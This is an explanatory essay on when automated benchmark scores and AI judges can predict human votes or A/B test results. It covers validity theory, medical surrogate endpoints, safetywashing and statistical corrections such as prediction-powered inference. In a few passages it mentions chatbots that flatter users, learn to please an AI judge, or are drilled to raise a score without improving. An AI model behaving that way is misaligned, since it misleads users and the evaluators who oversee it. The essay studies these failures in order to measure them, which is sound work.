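Companies can test how a new version of a chatbot affects real users by giving it to a random group and comparing that group's behaviour with everyone else's. These A/B tests take days and need many users, so companies would like to predict the results from automated scores.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from the music service Spotify, explains why an AI judge's agreement with human judgement is not enough to show which version of a product is better. If the judge's errors differ between versions, they can reverse the apparent effect of a change. Suppose that an old support chatbot solves 60% of customers' problems and a new, more confident one solves 58%. The judge recognises every success, but it also accepts 10% of the old version's failures and 20% of the new version's. The old version then scores 64% (60 + 4) and the new one 66.4%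 (58 + 8.4), so the new version scores higher even though it solves fewer problems.

Random error also weakens the observed relation. In one of Schultzberg's examples, it lowers the share of variation explained from 60% to 24%. Schultzberg also examined real data on 183 changes from an archive of experiments by the news site Upworthy. There the relation was weak even though both measurements were precise, so random error was not the problem. The proposed decision rule would have sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

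Results from other companies are more encouraging. In *A/B Agent* (2026), an AI judge graded proposed product strategies, and its overall grades correlated at 0.67 with live test results. However, the judge graded plans, not a chatbot's answers.

The most direct evidence on chatbots comes from Meta. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a new version of an assistant would make people use it more. They trained a language model to estimate, from a conversation and the assistant's latest answer, whether the user would return within six hours. Each new version answered the same 4,832 prompts, and the team averaged the estimates for its answers. They then used a formula to convert the difference between that average and the current version's into a predicted change in use over seven days.

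After settling on the formula, the team tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests. The method achieved an F1 score of 81.1%, which combines the share of predicted effects that the live tests confirmed with the share of real effects that the method predicted. Without the conversion formula, the same estimates scored only 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times, which the full method never did. Even a score trained on users' behaviour was therefore unreliable until the team corrected it with the formula.

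The 113 comparisons are not independent, because some share a version of the assistant, and the team chose its analysis after the results were known. Agreement was also weaker when the two versions were similarly capable, as expected from range restriction. Still, the results are good evidence that an automated score can predict whether people will come back to an assistant. They may come back because an answer helped them, because it flattered them, or because it was wrong and they had to ask again.

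## Is a benchmark valid if all it does is predict?

A company that only wants people to return to its assistant may not care why they return, as long as an automated score correctly predicts whether they will. Long before chatbots, psychologists argued over whether correct prediction is enough to make a test valid. *Disagreement over the best way to use the word 'validity'* (Newton and Shaw, 2015) reports that in 1921 a committee of American education researchers defined the problem of validity as determining what a test measures. Yet many early testers judged a test used for prediction solely by how well it predicted, whether or not it measured anything.

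### Four theories of validity

A committee of American psychologists introduced the idea of construct validity in the early 1950s, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They argue that one validates an inference from a test's scores, not the test itself, so the same test can support one conclusion but not another. For example, an employer might use a block-arranging test to choose workers who will never handle blocks. The employer only needs the scores to predict good work.

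One of their invented examples shows when more is necessary. Scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, it is enough to report the correlation and describe the study. It would make little sense to ask for a different interpretation of the scores, because none has been offered.

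This changes once a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, since it might measure academic ambition instead. If the test measures anxiety, high scorers should seem tense to people who know them, and patients with anxiety disorders should score higher than other people. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to career plans. In the example, the scores correlate at 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career plans or social class. These results make the anxiety explanation more credible.

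Cronbach and Meehl call such a set of connected predictions a nomological network. Its laws link constructs to each other and to observable things, and a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. When a prediction fails, the test or the theory may be wrong.

Messick went further in *Validity* (1987) and argued that construct validity is the only kind. A test's content, its correlations with a criterion and the social consequences of testing all become evidence about what a score means and how people should use it. A correlation with a criterion is therefore never enough by itself. As Messick explained in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), it has to make sense given what the test and the criterion are each supposed to measure. The correlation is therefore a check on the criterion as well as the test.

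In 2007 Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen objected to treating every kind of validity as part of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues, whose framework for AI is close to theirs, summarise the objection as a concern that psychologists would undervalue tests that are simply useful. In Salaudeen and colleagues' Olympiad example, a test that reliably predicts accuracy in linear algebra may be valid for that use, whether it measures mathematical reasoning or pattern recognition.

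The validity theorist Michael Kane replied in *Terminology, Emphasis, and Utility in Validation* (2008) that developers may interpret a score narrowly, as performance on a certain kind of task, but that this doesn't support a richer interpretation and they should label the test accordingly. AI developers often don't do this. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of Anthropic presenting results on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, as evidence of graduate-level reasoning.

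Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) set the strictest requirement in *The Concept of Validity*. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Even a high correlation cannot establish this, because two things can rise together without either causing the other. Researchers should therefore study how the attribute produces the scores, instead of how the scores relate to other measurements. In an earlier paper, *Validity and Truth*, they put the idea more simply, saying that a test is valid for an attribute if it is true that its scores measure that attribute.

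### One mathematics test, four claims

GSM8K, the test of arithmetic word problems, correlated at 0.78 with Chatbot Arena ratings in the MixEval comparison. Salaudeen and colleagues decide what such a figure supports by first asking whether a claim is about the thing measured, another criterion or a construct. They then ask whether the evidence bears on the claim directly or only through a construct.

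| Claim | Does the correlation of 0.78 support it? | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a high GSM8K score can solve new arithmetic word problems | No | A representative choice of problems, and tests with other wordings |
| Models with higher GSM8K scores tend to win more votes | Yes, for models like those compared | Further checks with new models and new votes |
| GSM8K measures mathematical reasoning | No | Agreement with other reasoning tests, and little effect of memorised answers |
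| GSM8K measures helpfulness | Hardly | A reason why helpfulness should affect arithmetic, and tests that rule out other explanations |

The last claim fails under all four theories. If a developer told a chatbot to give correct but curt answers and ignore follow-up questions, its GSM8K score would probably stay the same, but its users would find it less helpful. Cronbach and Meehl would count this as a failed prediction. Messick would look for an explanation that covers both arithmetic and votes, and general capability is more plausible than helpfulness. Borsboom and colleagues would reject the claim even if the correlation were perfect, because being more helpful doesn't make a chatbot better at arithmetic. Lissitz and Samuelsen's defence of useful predictors covers only the use of GSM8K to forecast votes.

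All four theories also allow the second claim, that GSM8K forecasts votes among such models, but they differ on whether to call this validity. Some theorists prefer the name "predictive utility", and Kane read Lissitz and Samuelsen as moving many questions from validity to utility. Newton and Shaw think much of the dispute is about a label, since hardly anyone denies that testers should examine what a test measures, whether it leads to good decisions and what its wider effects are. They suggest that the profession could stop using the word "validity".

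Calling a benchmark "valid" can still mislead developers, because they can't tell from the word alone whether the benchmark measures something, forecasts something or does both. Under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, a test can be valid yet biased or imprecise. For example, GSM8K could be valid for arithmetic ability even if its scores had no correlation with votes and it marked some correct answers wrong because of their format.

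Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, avoid the problem by writing out what an inference depends on:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured performance of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the inference. The symbol ∧ means "and". For GSM8K, the inference might be that a new model with a higher score will win more votes than the current one. This inference relies on the scores, the known correlation, and the assumptions that the new model resembles those already compared, that its developer hasn't trained it on the test, and that visitors still want the same things. Anyone who doubts an assumption can look for evidence about it, and if the evidence is poor, the developer must make a weaker claim.

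### Is prediction enough?

The case for relying on prediction alone is that developers can check forecasts by counting votes, but constructs such as helpfulness are often vague, and developers may never agree on how to define them. If a developer had insisted on a convincing theory before using a test, they might also have chosen BoolQ, for its realistic questions, over GSM8K, which predicts votes much better.

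Prediction can also come before understanding. Cronbach and Meehl recall that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. Without this agreement, psychologists would have discarded the scale, as they had discarded reaction time. They came to trust the scale over a teacher's judgement only later.

The argument against calling such a benchmark valid is that a correlation gives no guidance about situations where nobody has measured it. Cronbach and Meehl make this point about counsellors, who often have to predict how a person will behave in circumstances that no study has covered. Developers are in a similar position whenever they train a new kind of model. If they think GSM8K predicts votes through general capability, they will expect it to work poorly among equally capable models and to miss a change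 of tone, but the 0.78 correlation alone gives them no reason to expect either. In *RSI Arena*, competition mathematics scores had almost no correlation with human ratings.

Some uses of benchmarks also have no criterion to predict. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Regulators have no long record of catastrophes to correlate with benchmark scores, so they have to argue from what a test measures to what a model might do, which requires construct validity.

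Judging a test only by how well it predicts a criterion also means that every disagreement counts as the test's error, even when the test is more accurate than the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People first noticed that some objects feel hotter than others, then found that the height of a mercury column roughly agrees with this feeling. If agreement with touch were the only standard, the thermometer would be considered wrong whenever the two differed. But people came to accept the thermometer as the better measure because different observers read the same value from it, samples of a substance melt at nearly the same reading, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands.

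People could come to trust an automated score over human votes in the same way. When visitors prefer a confident but false answer, a program that checks the facts should rate that answer lower than they do. Salaudeen and colleagues describe two faults in criteria, and votes have both. A criterion is contaminated when something irrelevant affects it, as answer length affects votes, and deficient when it leaves out something relevant, such as an error that voters can't detect. But disagreement with voters isn't by itself evidence that a score is better. People came to trust the thermometer through many other observations, and an automated score would need comparable evidence, such as experts' checks or better decisions by users.

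A benchmark that only predicts human preference is enough for someone who ranks finished models and can regularly check the ranking against new votes. It is a much weaker basis for deciding how to change a model, because the change can break the relation between scores and votes that the prediction depends on.

### Tests that correlate with everything

Messick describes two main ways a score can misrepresent a construct. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as GSM8K would leave out nearly all of helpfulness. It may also be too broad, so that something outside the construct affects the scores. For example, a history test written in difficult language also measures reading ability, so poor readers score lower than their knowledge of history warrants.

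The unwanted influence can still improve a forecast. If the history test is meant to predict success in a course with a lot of difficult reading, its dependence on reading ability makes its predictions more accurate. Similarly, voters prefer long answers, so an AI judge that scores long answers higher can predict their votes better. A developer who adjusts the judge only to raise its correlation with votes therefore has no reason to remove this fault and may make it worse.

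Researchers therefore also need discriminant evidence to find out what a test measures. This evidence shows that the test's scores do not correlate closely with measures of other things. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a correlation can be too high. Children do better on intelligence tests as they grow older, but a question whose results correlated at 0.95 with age in a primary school would be suspect, because it would measure little except age. The correlations in the Llama 2 study have a similar weakness, since scores on nearly all the tests correlated with model size.

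A partial correlation can separate what a test shares with votes from what both share with general capability. If r is the correlation between test and votes, and a and b are their correlations with general capability, then

partial correlation = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

In the general-factor calculation, the invented nutrition test had a weight of 0.9 and votes had a weight of 0.8, and the two had a correlation of 0.72. Since 0.9 × 0.8 is also 0.72, the partial correlation is zero, and the test would not help predict which of several equally capable models people prefer. The politeness test had a lower correlation with votes, 0.64, from weights of 0.5 and 0.8. Its partial correlation is (0.64 − 0.40) / √(0.75 × 0.36), or 0.46. The nutrition test predicts votes better, even though only the politeness test measures something specific that voters care about.

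Researchers can't observe general capability directly, so they estimate it from other tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safetywashing*, a study of benchmarks that are supposed to measure how safe AI models are. They ran a principal component analysis on dozens of models' scores on standard capability tests. This finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, which they used as each model's capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and the models' results on each safety benchmark.

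Scores on many safety benchmarks largely rose with models' general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Developers could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing. But scores on tests of social bias had little relation to capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more.

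The scoring method can affect whether a test of calibration mainly reflects calibration or capability. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, which helps users decide when to trust it. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while model B is right 90% of the time and always states 99%. Only A is well calibrated. But B gets the better (lower) average Brier score, 0.10 (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99²) against 0.24 for A (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²), because it is right more often. Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy instead favors A, with a gap of 0 percentage points against 9 for B. Ren and colleagues likewise found that Brier scores followed capability much more closely than a direct measure of calibration error did.

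A high correlation with capability arguably doesn't make a safety benchmark wrong. A model that knows more does repeat fewer misconceptions, which is good for its users. Ren and colleagues' argument is mainly about what safety research should achieve. They want safety goals that can be separated from general progress, because extra research adds little if a property improves anyway as models become more capable. This is a reasonable basis for allocating research money, but it doesn't settle whether TruthfulQA measures truthfulness.

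That depends on how the trait being measured is defined, as a calculation by Cronbach and Meehl shows. They suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is then irrelevant to creativity. Similarly, if researchers defined truthfulness as independent of capability, a correlation of 0.8 with capability would make about 64% of the variation in TruthfulQA scores irrelevant. But if truthfulness includes knowing the truth, much of that 64% is part of what the test should measure. Helpfulness has the same ambiguity, since people presumably want a chatbot that is both capable and considerate.

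### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long dealt with measurements that predict an outcome but fail as targets. Finding out whether a drug prevents deaths can take years, so trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome, as blood pressure does for strokes.

After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this with two such drugs, encainide and flecainide. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. Each of the 1,498 patients had had fewer extra beats on one of the drugs in a preliminary phase. The researchers then randomly gave each patient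 either that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on a drug and 16 of those on placebo.

The original correlation was real, and the drugs did reduce the extra beats. But they also affected the heart in other ways, and this harm outweighed any benefit. The biostatistician Ross Prentice had stated a condition that rules out such cases in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Besides predicting the outcome, the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on it:

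P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The vertical line means "given". Once doctors know a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received should not change their estimate of the outcome. In the heart trial, learning the treatment would have changed that estimate. If the number of extra beats had captured the drugs' whole effect, and fewer beats meant a lower risk, fewer patients would have died on the drugs than on placebo.

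For a chatbot, the treatment is a change in training, the surrogate is a benchmark score and the outcome is a vote. Suppose that two new versions of a chatbot both score 70% on a mathematics test, one because it had better training data and the other because it was drilled on the question format. Prentice's condition holds only if people like both equally, which is unlikely. *RSI Arena* found no visible relation between gains in benchmark progress and gains in rating, which gives some reason to doubt that the condition holds for benchmarks in general.

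As in medicine, then, the main danger is that a change can affect the outcome without affecting the score, or the reverse. Evidence about one kind of change also may not carry over to another. If one blood-pressure drug prevents strokes, it doesn't follow that every drug that lowers blood pressure will. Similarly, a benchmark that predicts the effect of better training data may not predict the effect of a new reward model.

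Chatbot developers can collect votes on a new version within days and withdraw it if people dislike it, so they can often measure human preference directly instead of relying on an automated score. Votes collected that quickly can't capture effects that take months to appear, such as those of constant flattery.

Two differences make the problem worse for chatbots. First, developers who train a chatbot with a reward model adjust it in thousands of small steps to improve one score, which chemists don't usually do with a drug, and this gives errors in the score far more opportunity to grow. Second, death is an unambiguous outcome that matters for its own sake, whereas a vote is itself a surrogate for whether a chatbot is good for its users. A benchmark that predicts votes is a surrogate for a surrogate, so Prentice's condition would have to hold at both steps.

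### Evidence that benchmark designers offer

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language model benchmarks to find out how often their designers offer evidence of construct validity. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

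| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark is supposed to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

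Nearly half the papers in the review offered no evidence of construct validity. The share that did, 53.4%, may give too favourable an impression, because the review accepted many kinds of evidence, including a designer's argument that the benchmark reflects what users want. The figure is also somewhat uncertain, because when two experts separately reviewed 46 of the papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

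Of the definitions in these papers, 47.8% were of concepts that researchers define in several ways or have not clearly defined, such as harmlessness, so even a clear definition is often open to dispute. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These need no theory of what the benchmark measures, and even someone interested only in prediction should require them.

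Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define what they want to measure, then check that nothing else affects the score. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, models had to answer in a particular format, which can be difficult in itself. Designers can test formatting separately or let the model try again. The questions should also be representative. For example, competition mathematics problems for students without calculators keep the arithmetic easy, so good results on them may not carry over to problems with larger numbers.

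### Networks of constructs for AI

Some researchers want benchmark designers to work out a network of constructs before they write any questions. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that this approach, which comes from Cronbach and Meehl, suits language models better than its rivals. Borsboom and colleagues' definition requires that an ability such as reasoning exist inside a model and cause its answers. Researchers have traced the internal mechanisms behind some narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers, but Freiesleben considers this too little to show that a general ability to reason exists. Messick's approach avoids this problem but gives less help in working out what reasoning is.

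Freiesleben proposes starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities with three levels. The bottom level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or drawing a conclusion from two statements. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, and the top level is a general factor. A benchmark designer would first test the narrow tasks, then check whether the results are related as the theory predicts. A single test of number sequences could not count as a test of reasoning, because reasoning also includes other tasks and is expected to relate to memory and other abilities.

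Language models make some of this easier. Psychologists can rarely persuade the same people to take hundreds of tests, but a researcher can run one model on as many as the budget allows. High correlations between different abilities would not automatically count against a test, because the theory predicts them. Researchers would instead check whether two reasoning tests correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a memory test.

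The difficulty is that the theory describes people, and abilities may be organised differently in language models. Freiesleben accepts this, but wants to begin with the human theory so that words such as "reasoning" keep the meaning that users expect. A network also needs reasonably stable relations, and the relations between benchmarks are sometimes unstable. In Sha and Zhao's analysis, for example, the correlation between mathematics and story reasoning was positive or negative depending on the group of models, and a network would have to explain why.

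Helpfulness would need its own network, because the theory of human mental abilities does not cover how well someone assists others. This network might predict that people make better decisions with a more helpful chatbot, and that padding an answer with repetition does not make it more helpful. Researchers could test both predictions. An automated score that rose with padding would fail the second test, even if it agreed with voters.

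Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use such a network to measure how valid their tests are. As a result, the construct validity of many popular psychological measures remains unknown.

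## Under what conditions can an automated score stand in for human votes?

A developer who only wants to forecast votes doesn't need to define helpfulness, but the forecast must be accurate for the next model as well as for those already ranked. The developer can check most of the conditions for this with past votes and a modest number of new ones.

### Six conditions and how to test them

1. The claim names an outcome that someone can observe. "Version B is more helpful" does not, because helpfulness is a construct. "Version B will win more than half of the blind votes against version A in January" does. The developer should write the claim down before seeing the score.

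2. The score predicts votes between models as close in quality as those under comparison. Because of range restriction, a correlation across a wide field can't show this. The developer can take past pairs of models with similar but clearly different human ratings and count how often the score favours the one people prefer. If it is right for 27 of 40 independent pairs, the 95% interval runs from 52% to 80%, so it may be little better than tossing a coin.

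3. The correlation holds for models and dates that played no part in choosing the benchmark. The developer fixes the questions, the judge and the scoring rule, then predicts the ratings of models that appear later, preferably from several companies. Meta checked its forecasts of assistant use in a similar way, on eight later A/B tests.

4. The correlation also holds within each kind of prompt and each language that matters, and in safety cases. An average can hide a failure. If a new version wins 58% of votes on most prompts but only 30% on the 5% that are in Persian, it still wins 56.6% overall. For safety, the share of harmful requests that the model helps with is a better outcome to predict than votes.

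5. Nobody has trained the models to raise the score or picked versions by it. If the developers' records don't settle this, an evaluator can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. New questions won't expose a chatbot that has learned to please the judge. For that, the evaluator has to check whether models trained with the judge win fewer votes than their scores predict.

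6. Someone collects fresh human votes at intervals and compares them with the score. With 400 votes and a judge that agrees with 80% of them, the measured gap between the judge's win rate and people's has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The gap must therefore change by about 6 points between two such checks before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The developer should decide beforehand how large a change would suspend the use of the score.

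A score that fails one of these tests may still support a narrower claim, for instance about English prompts only.

When the test hardly resembles a conversation, it matters most that the models differ clearly in capability and haven't been trained for the test. A nutrition test predicts votes only through general capability, so it can't separate equally capable models, and drilling a model on the question format raises its score without winning it more votes. A test made of real users' requests has less of both problems, because equally capable chatbots can still differ in how well they answer the requests, and training that improves the answers will probably please some voters too.

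Checking scores against votes on later models also matters more for a nutrition test than for a realistic one. If a realistic test has agreed with votes so far, its content gives some reason to expect that to continue. The only evidence for the nutrition test is its past correlation with votes, which may disappear when developers change how they train models.

### Correcting a judge with a few hundred votes

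*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a developer cannot remove an AI judge's bias by analysing its verdicts alone. A judge may often pick model B because B is better or because the judge favours B's presentation, and the verdicts look the same in both cases. The developer also cannot assume that every judge has the same bias. Among 15 judges, the preference for long answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. To separate quality from bias, the developer needs either further evidence, such as human votes, or an assumption, which they must state and test.

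Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a general way to combine many machine predictions with a few real measurements. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied it to comparing AI models. The judge rates a large set of prompts without votes, and both the judge and people rate a smaller set. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, then

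estimated win rate = judge's average on prompts without votes + average of (human − judge) on prompts with votes

The last term measures the judge's bias and removes it. Suppose a judge gives a new model a 62% win rate against the old one on 10,000 prompts. On 400 other prompts, the judge gives it 61% and people give it 55%. The judge is 6 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is

0.62 + (0.55 − 0.61) = 0.56

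How much the judge's verdicts help depends on how often it agrees with people on single prompts. Suppose it agrees with them on 80% of the 400 and disagrees on the other 80 prompts. To be 6 points too generous, it must have given the new model 52 wins where people chose the old model, and the reverse 28 times. The difference between the human and the judge's verdict is therefore −1 on 13% of prompts, +1 on 7% and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.20 − 0.06², or 0.1964. The variance of the corrected estimate has one part from each set of prompts:

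0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000 + 0.1964 / 400 = 0.000024 + 0.000491 = 0.000515

An estimate from the 400 votes alone would have a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 / 400, or 0.000619. This is 1.20 times the variance with the judge included, so adding the judge reduces the variance as much as collecting about 20% more human votes.

The simple correction gives the judge's verdicts full weight, although they are often wrong. *PPI++* (2023) lets the data choose a weight, λ:

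estimated win rate = human average + λ × (judge's average without votes − judge's average with votes)

With λ = 1 this is the estimate above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight is the covariance between human and judge verdicts, divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts and a small adjustment for the sizes of the two sets. Both choose the new model on 48% of the 400 prompts, so the covariance is 0.48 − 0.55 × 0.61, or 0.1445. Then

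λ = 0.1445 / (0.61 × 0.39 × (1 + 400/10,000)) = 0.584

The estimate becomes 0.55 + 0.584 × 0.01, or 55.6%, and its variance is (0.2475 − 0.584 × 0.1445)/400, or 0.000408.

| Method | Estimated win rate | Variance | Standard error | Equivalent number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 votes alone | 55.0% | 0.000619 | 2.5 points | 400 |
| Votes and judge, full weight | 56.0% | 0.000515 | 2.3 points | 481 |
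| Votes and judge, tuned weight | 55.6% | 0.000408 | 2.0 points | 607 |

The judge's own average of 62% looks far more precise than any of these because its standard error is only 0.5 points, but the standard error does not account for the judge's bias.

Even an unlimited number of verdicts from the same judge would raise the gain only from 52% to 55%. A judge that agreed with 85% of votes instead of 80% would raise it to almost 90%. With 75% agreement, close to what GPT-4 achieved on a sample of Arena votes, an estimate that gave the judge's verdicts full weight would be slightly less precise than one from the votes alone. With a tuned weight, the estimate would still be as precise as one from about 30% more votes. According to *PPI++*, tuning is essentially never worse than using only the human data.

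An older type of correction uses the judge's error rates. In the example, the judge correctly labels 87% of the wins that people award and wrongly labels 29% of the losses as wins. A true win rate of about 57% would then produce the observed 62%, since 0.87 × 0.57 + 0.29 × 0.43 is about 0.62. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived conditions under which prediction-powered estimates are more precise than this older correction.

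The correction works however bad the judge is, but only if the 400 prompts are drawn at random from the same population as the 10,000. If people voted only on English prompts, the correction would adjust the scores in every language for the judge's bias on English. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the judge's predictions must not depend on the data used for the correction. A developer who rewrites the judge's instructions until its scores match those 400 votes will underestimate its bias on the other prompts, and needs a separate set of votes for revising the instructions.

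Arena's own votes don't fit the basic method either, because the site chooses which models to pair based on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings from such data. Another extension, in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025), relies less on the judge as evidence of its errors builds up, and uses only human data if the judge is too inaccurate. All these methods estimate how people would vote, so they keep any bias in the votes.

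### Placing a new model without votes on it

Prediction-powered inference needs human votes on the new model. Two methods from 2026 use only past human votes on other models and have AI judges compare the new model with those models.

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, found that judges often put models in the right order but too far apart. The usual procedure records a narrow preference and an overwhelming one as the same win, and so treats the judge as more certain than it is. In their method, conformal Elo estimation, the judge grades both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, in both orders of presentation. The average difference in grades, s, becomes a probability:

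P(people prefer the new model's answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

Past human votes between other models determine β, which was between 0.36 and 0.60 for the eight judges tested. With β = 0.5, a one-grade lead gives a 62% probability of winning, and a six-grade lead gives 95%. The Bradley–Terry model then uses these probabilities in place of wins and losses.

Kargi and Salinas held out each of 55 Arena models in turn and predicted its human rating. Using the judges' grades reduced the average error from 45.9 to 17.9 points (13.6 to 24.5, depending on the judge) but hardly changed the order of the models. Most of the gain seems to come from correcting the judges' overconfidence, not from the grades themselves. Treating every win as a 75% probability gave an error of 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for the grades in the same comparison, although the researchers could choose 75% only after seeing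 the results.

The method is called "conformal" because of how it sets its margin of error. For each of 27 models with known human ratings, it divides the absolute error of the judge's estimate by that estimate's standard error. The margin for a 90% interval is the 26th smallest of these 27 ratios multiplied by the new model's standard error. If the ratio is 4 and the standard error is 10 points, the interval extends 40 points each way. Typical intervals were 74 to 143 points wide in total, depending on the judge. They are narrow enough to tell a leading model from an average one, but too wide to rank today's top ten, which are often only a few points apart.

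The guarantee assumes that the new model is exchangeable with the old ones, as if all were random draws from the same population. When Kargi and Salinas applied the margins to a newer set of Arena models, the 90% intervals contained only 71% of the human ratings. On a French voting site, they contained 82%. Recalculating the margins with human ratings from the new setting restored coverage to about 94% in both cases, which is good evidence for collecting new votes. The method worked better over shorter periods. With margins based only on models that appeared before a date in May 2025, the intervals for later models contained 93% of the ratings, and the average error was 25 points.

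Results also varied by language. The average error was 21 points on English prompts and 91 on Persian ones, partly because there were only 158 Persian prompts. On the French site, two Qwen judges ranked models much less accurately than before. One of them changed its choice in 47% of comparisons when the answers swapped places, which a developer can check for without any votes.

The other method, ANCHOR, also corrects for particular biases of each judge. Its name refers to past human votes, not to an anchor model like Arena-Hard's. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, assume that if P is the chance that a judge prefers the new model's answer to an old model's, then

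log(P / (1 − P)) = c × (ξ of new model − ξ of old model) + h

Here ξ is a model's strength according to human votes, c is how strongly the judge responds to differences in strength, and h is its bias for or against features of the two answers, such as their length. The method first estimates the old models' strengths from human votes, then c and h from the judge's past verdicts on those models. The new model's ξ is then the only unknown. Suppose a judge with c = 1.5 prefers the new model in 70% of comparisons with one old model, and h is 0.25 because the new model writes longer answers. The left-hand side is 0.85, so the difference in strength is (0.85 − 0.25)/1.5, or 0.40. People should then prefer the new model about 60% of the time. A final step corrects for errors in the estimates of c, h and the old strengths.

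Zhou and colleagues tested ANCHOR on 20 Chatbot Arena models, again holding out one at a time. The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was about 32 rating points (0.182 on the scale of ξ). Pooling all human and judge verdicts without correcting for bias gave an error of about 50 points. On average, ANCHOR placed a model 0.55 ranks from its position in the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the next best method. These errors are not directly comparable with those of conformal Elo estimation, because the models and the measures of error differ.

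ANCHOR's 95% intervals were too narrow. They contained the human rating for 14 of the 20 models, when about 19 would be expected. Part of the shortfall comes from uncertainty in the human ratings, which the intervals leave out.

Adding more verdicts from automated judges can't make the method arbitrarily precise, because only human votes can set the scale of the differences between chatbots. The judges' verdicts would be the same if every gap in human-rated strength were twice as large and every judge were half as sensitive. In a simulation with 1,000 human votes, raising the number of judge verdicts from 1,000 to 16,000 barely changed the part of the error due to the human votes.

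ANCHOR assumes that each judge treats the new model as it treated the old ones, and that the recorded features capture the judge's biases. In simulations where the method had no data on length, a preference for long answers shifted new models to the wrong rank. A model trained by its developer to score well with the judge would violate the central assumption of both methods, and neither would detect this without new votes. Both methods are better suited to choosing which new models should get a full round of voting than to replacing that voting.

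### Deciding whether a judge may replace annotators

Developers also use AI judges in place of paid annotators, which requires the judge's individual verdicts to be good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the judge and that annotator each agree with the others.

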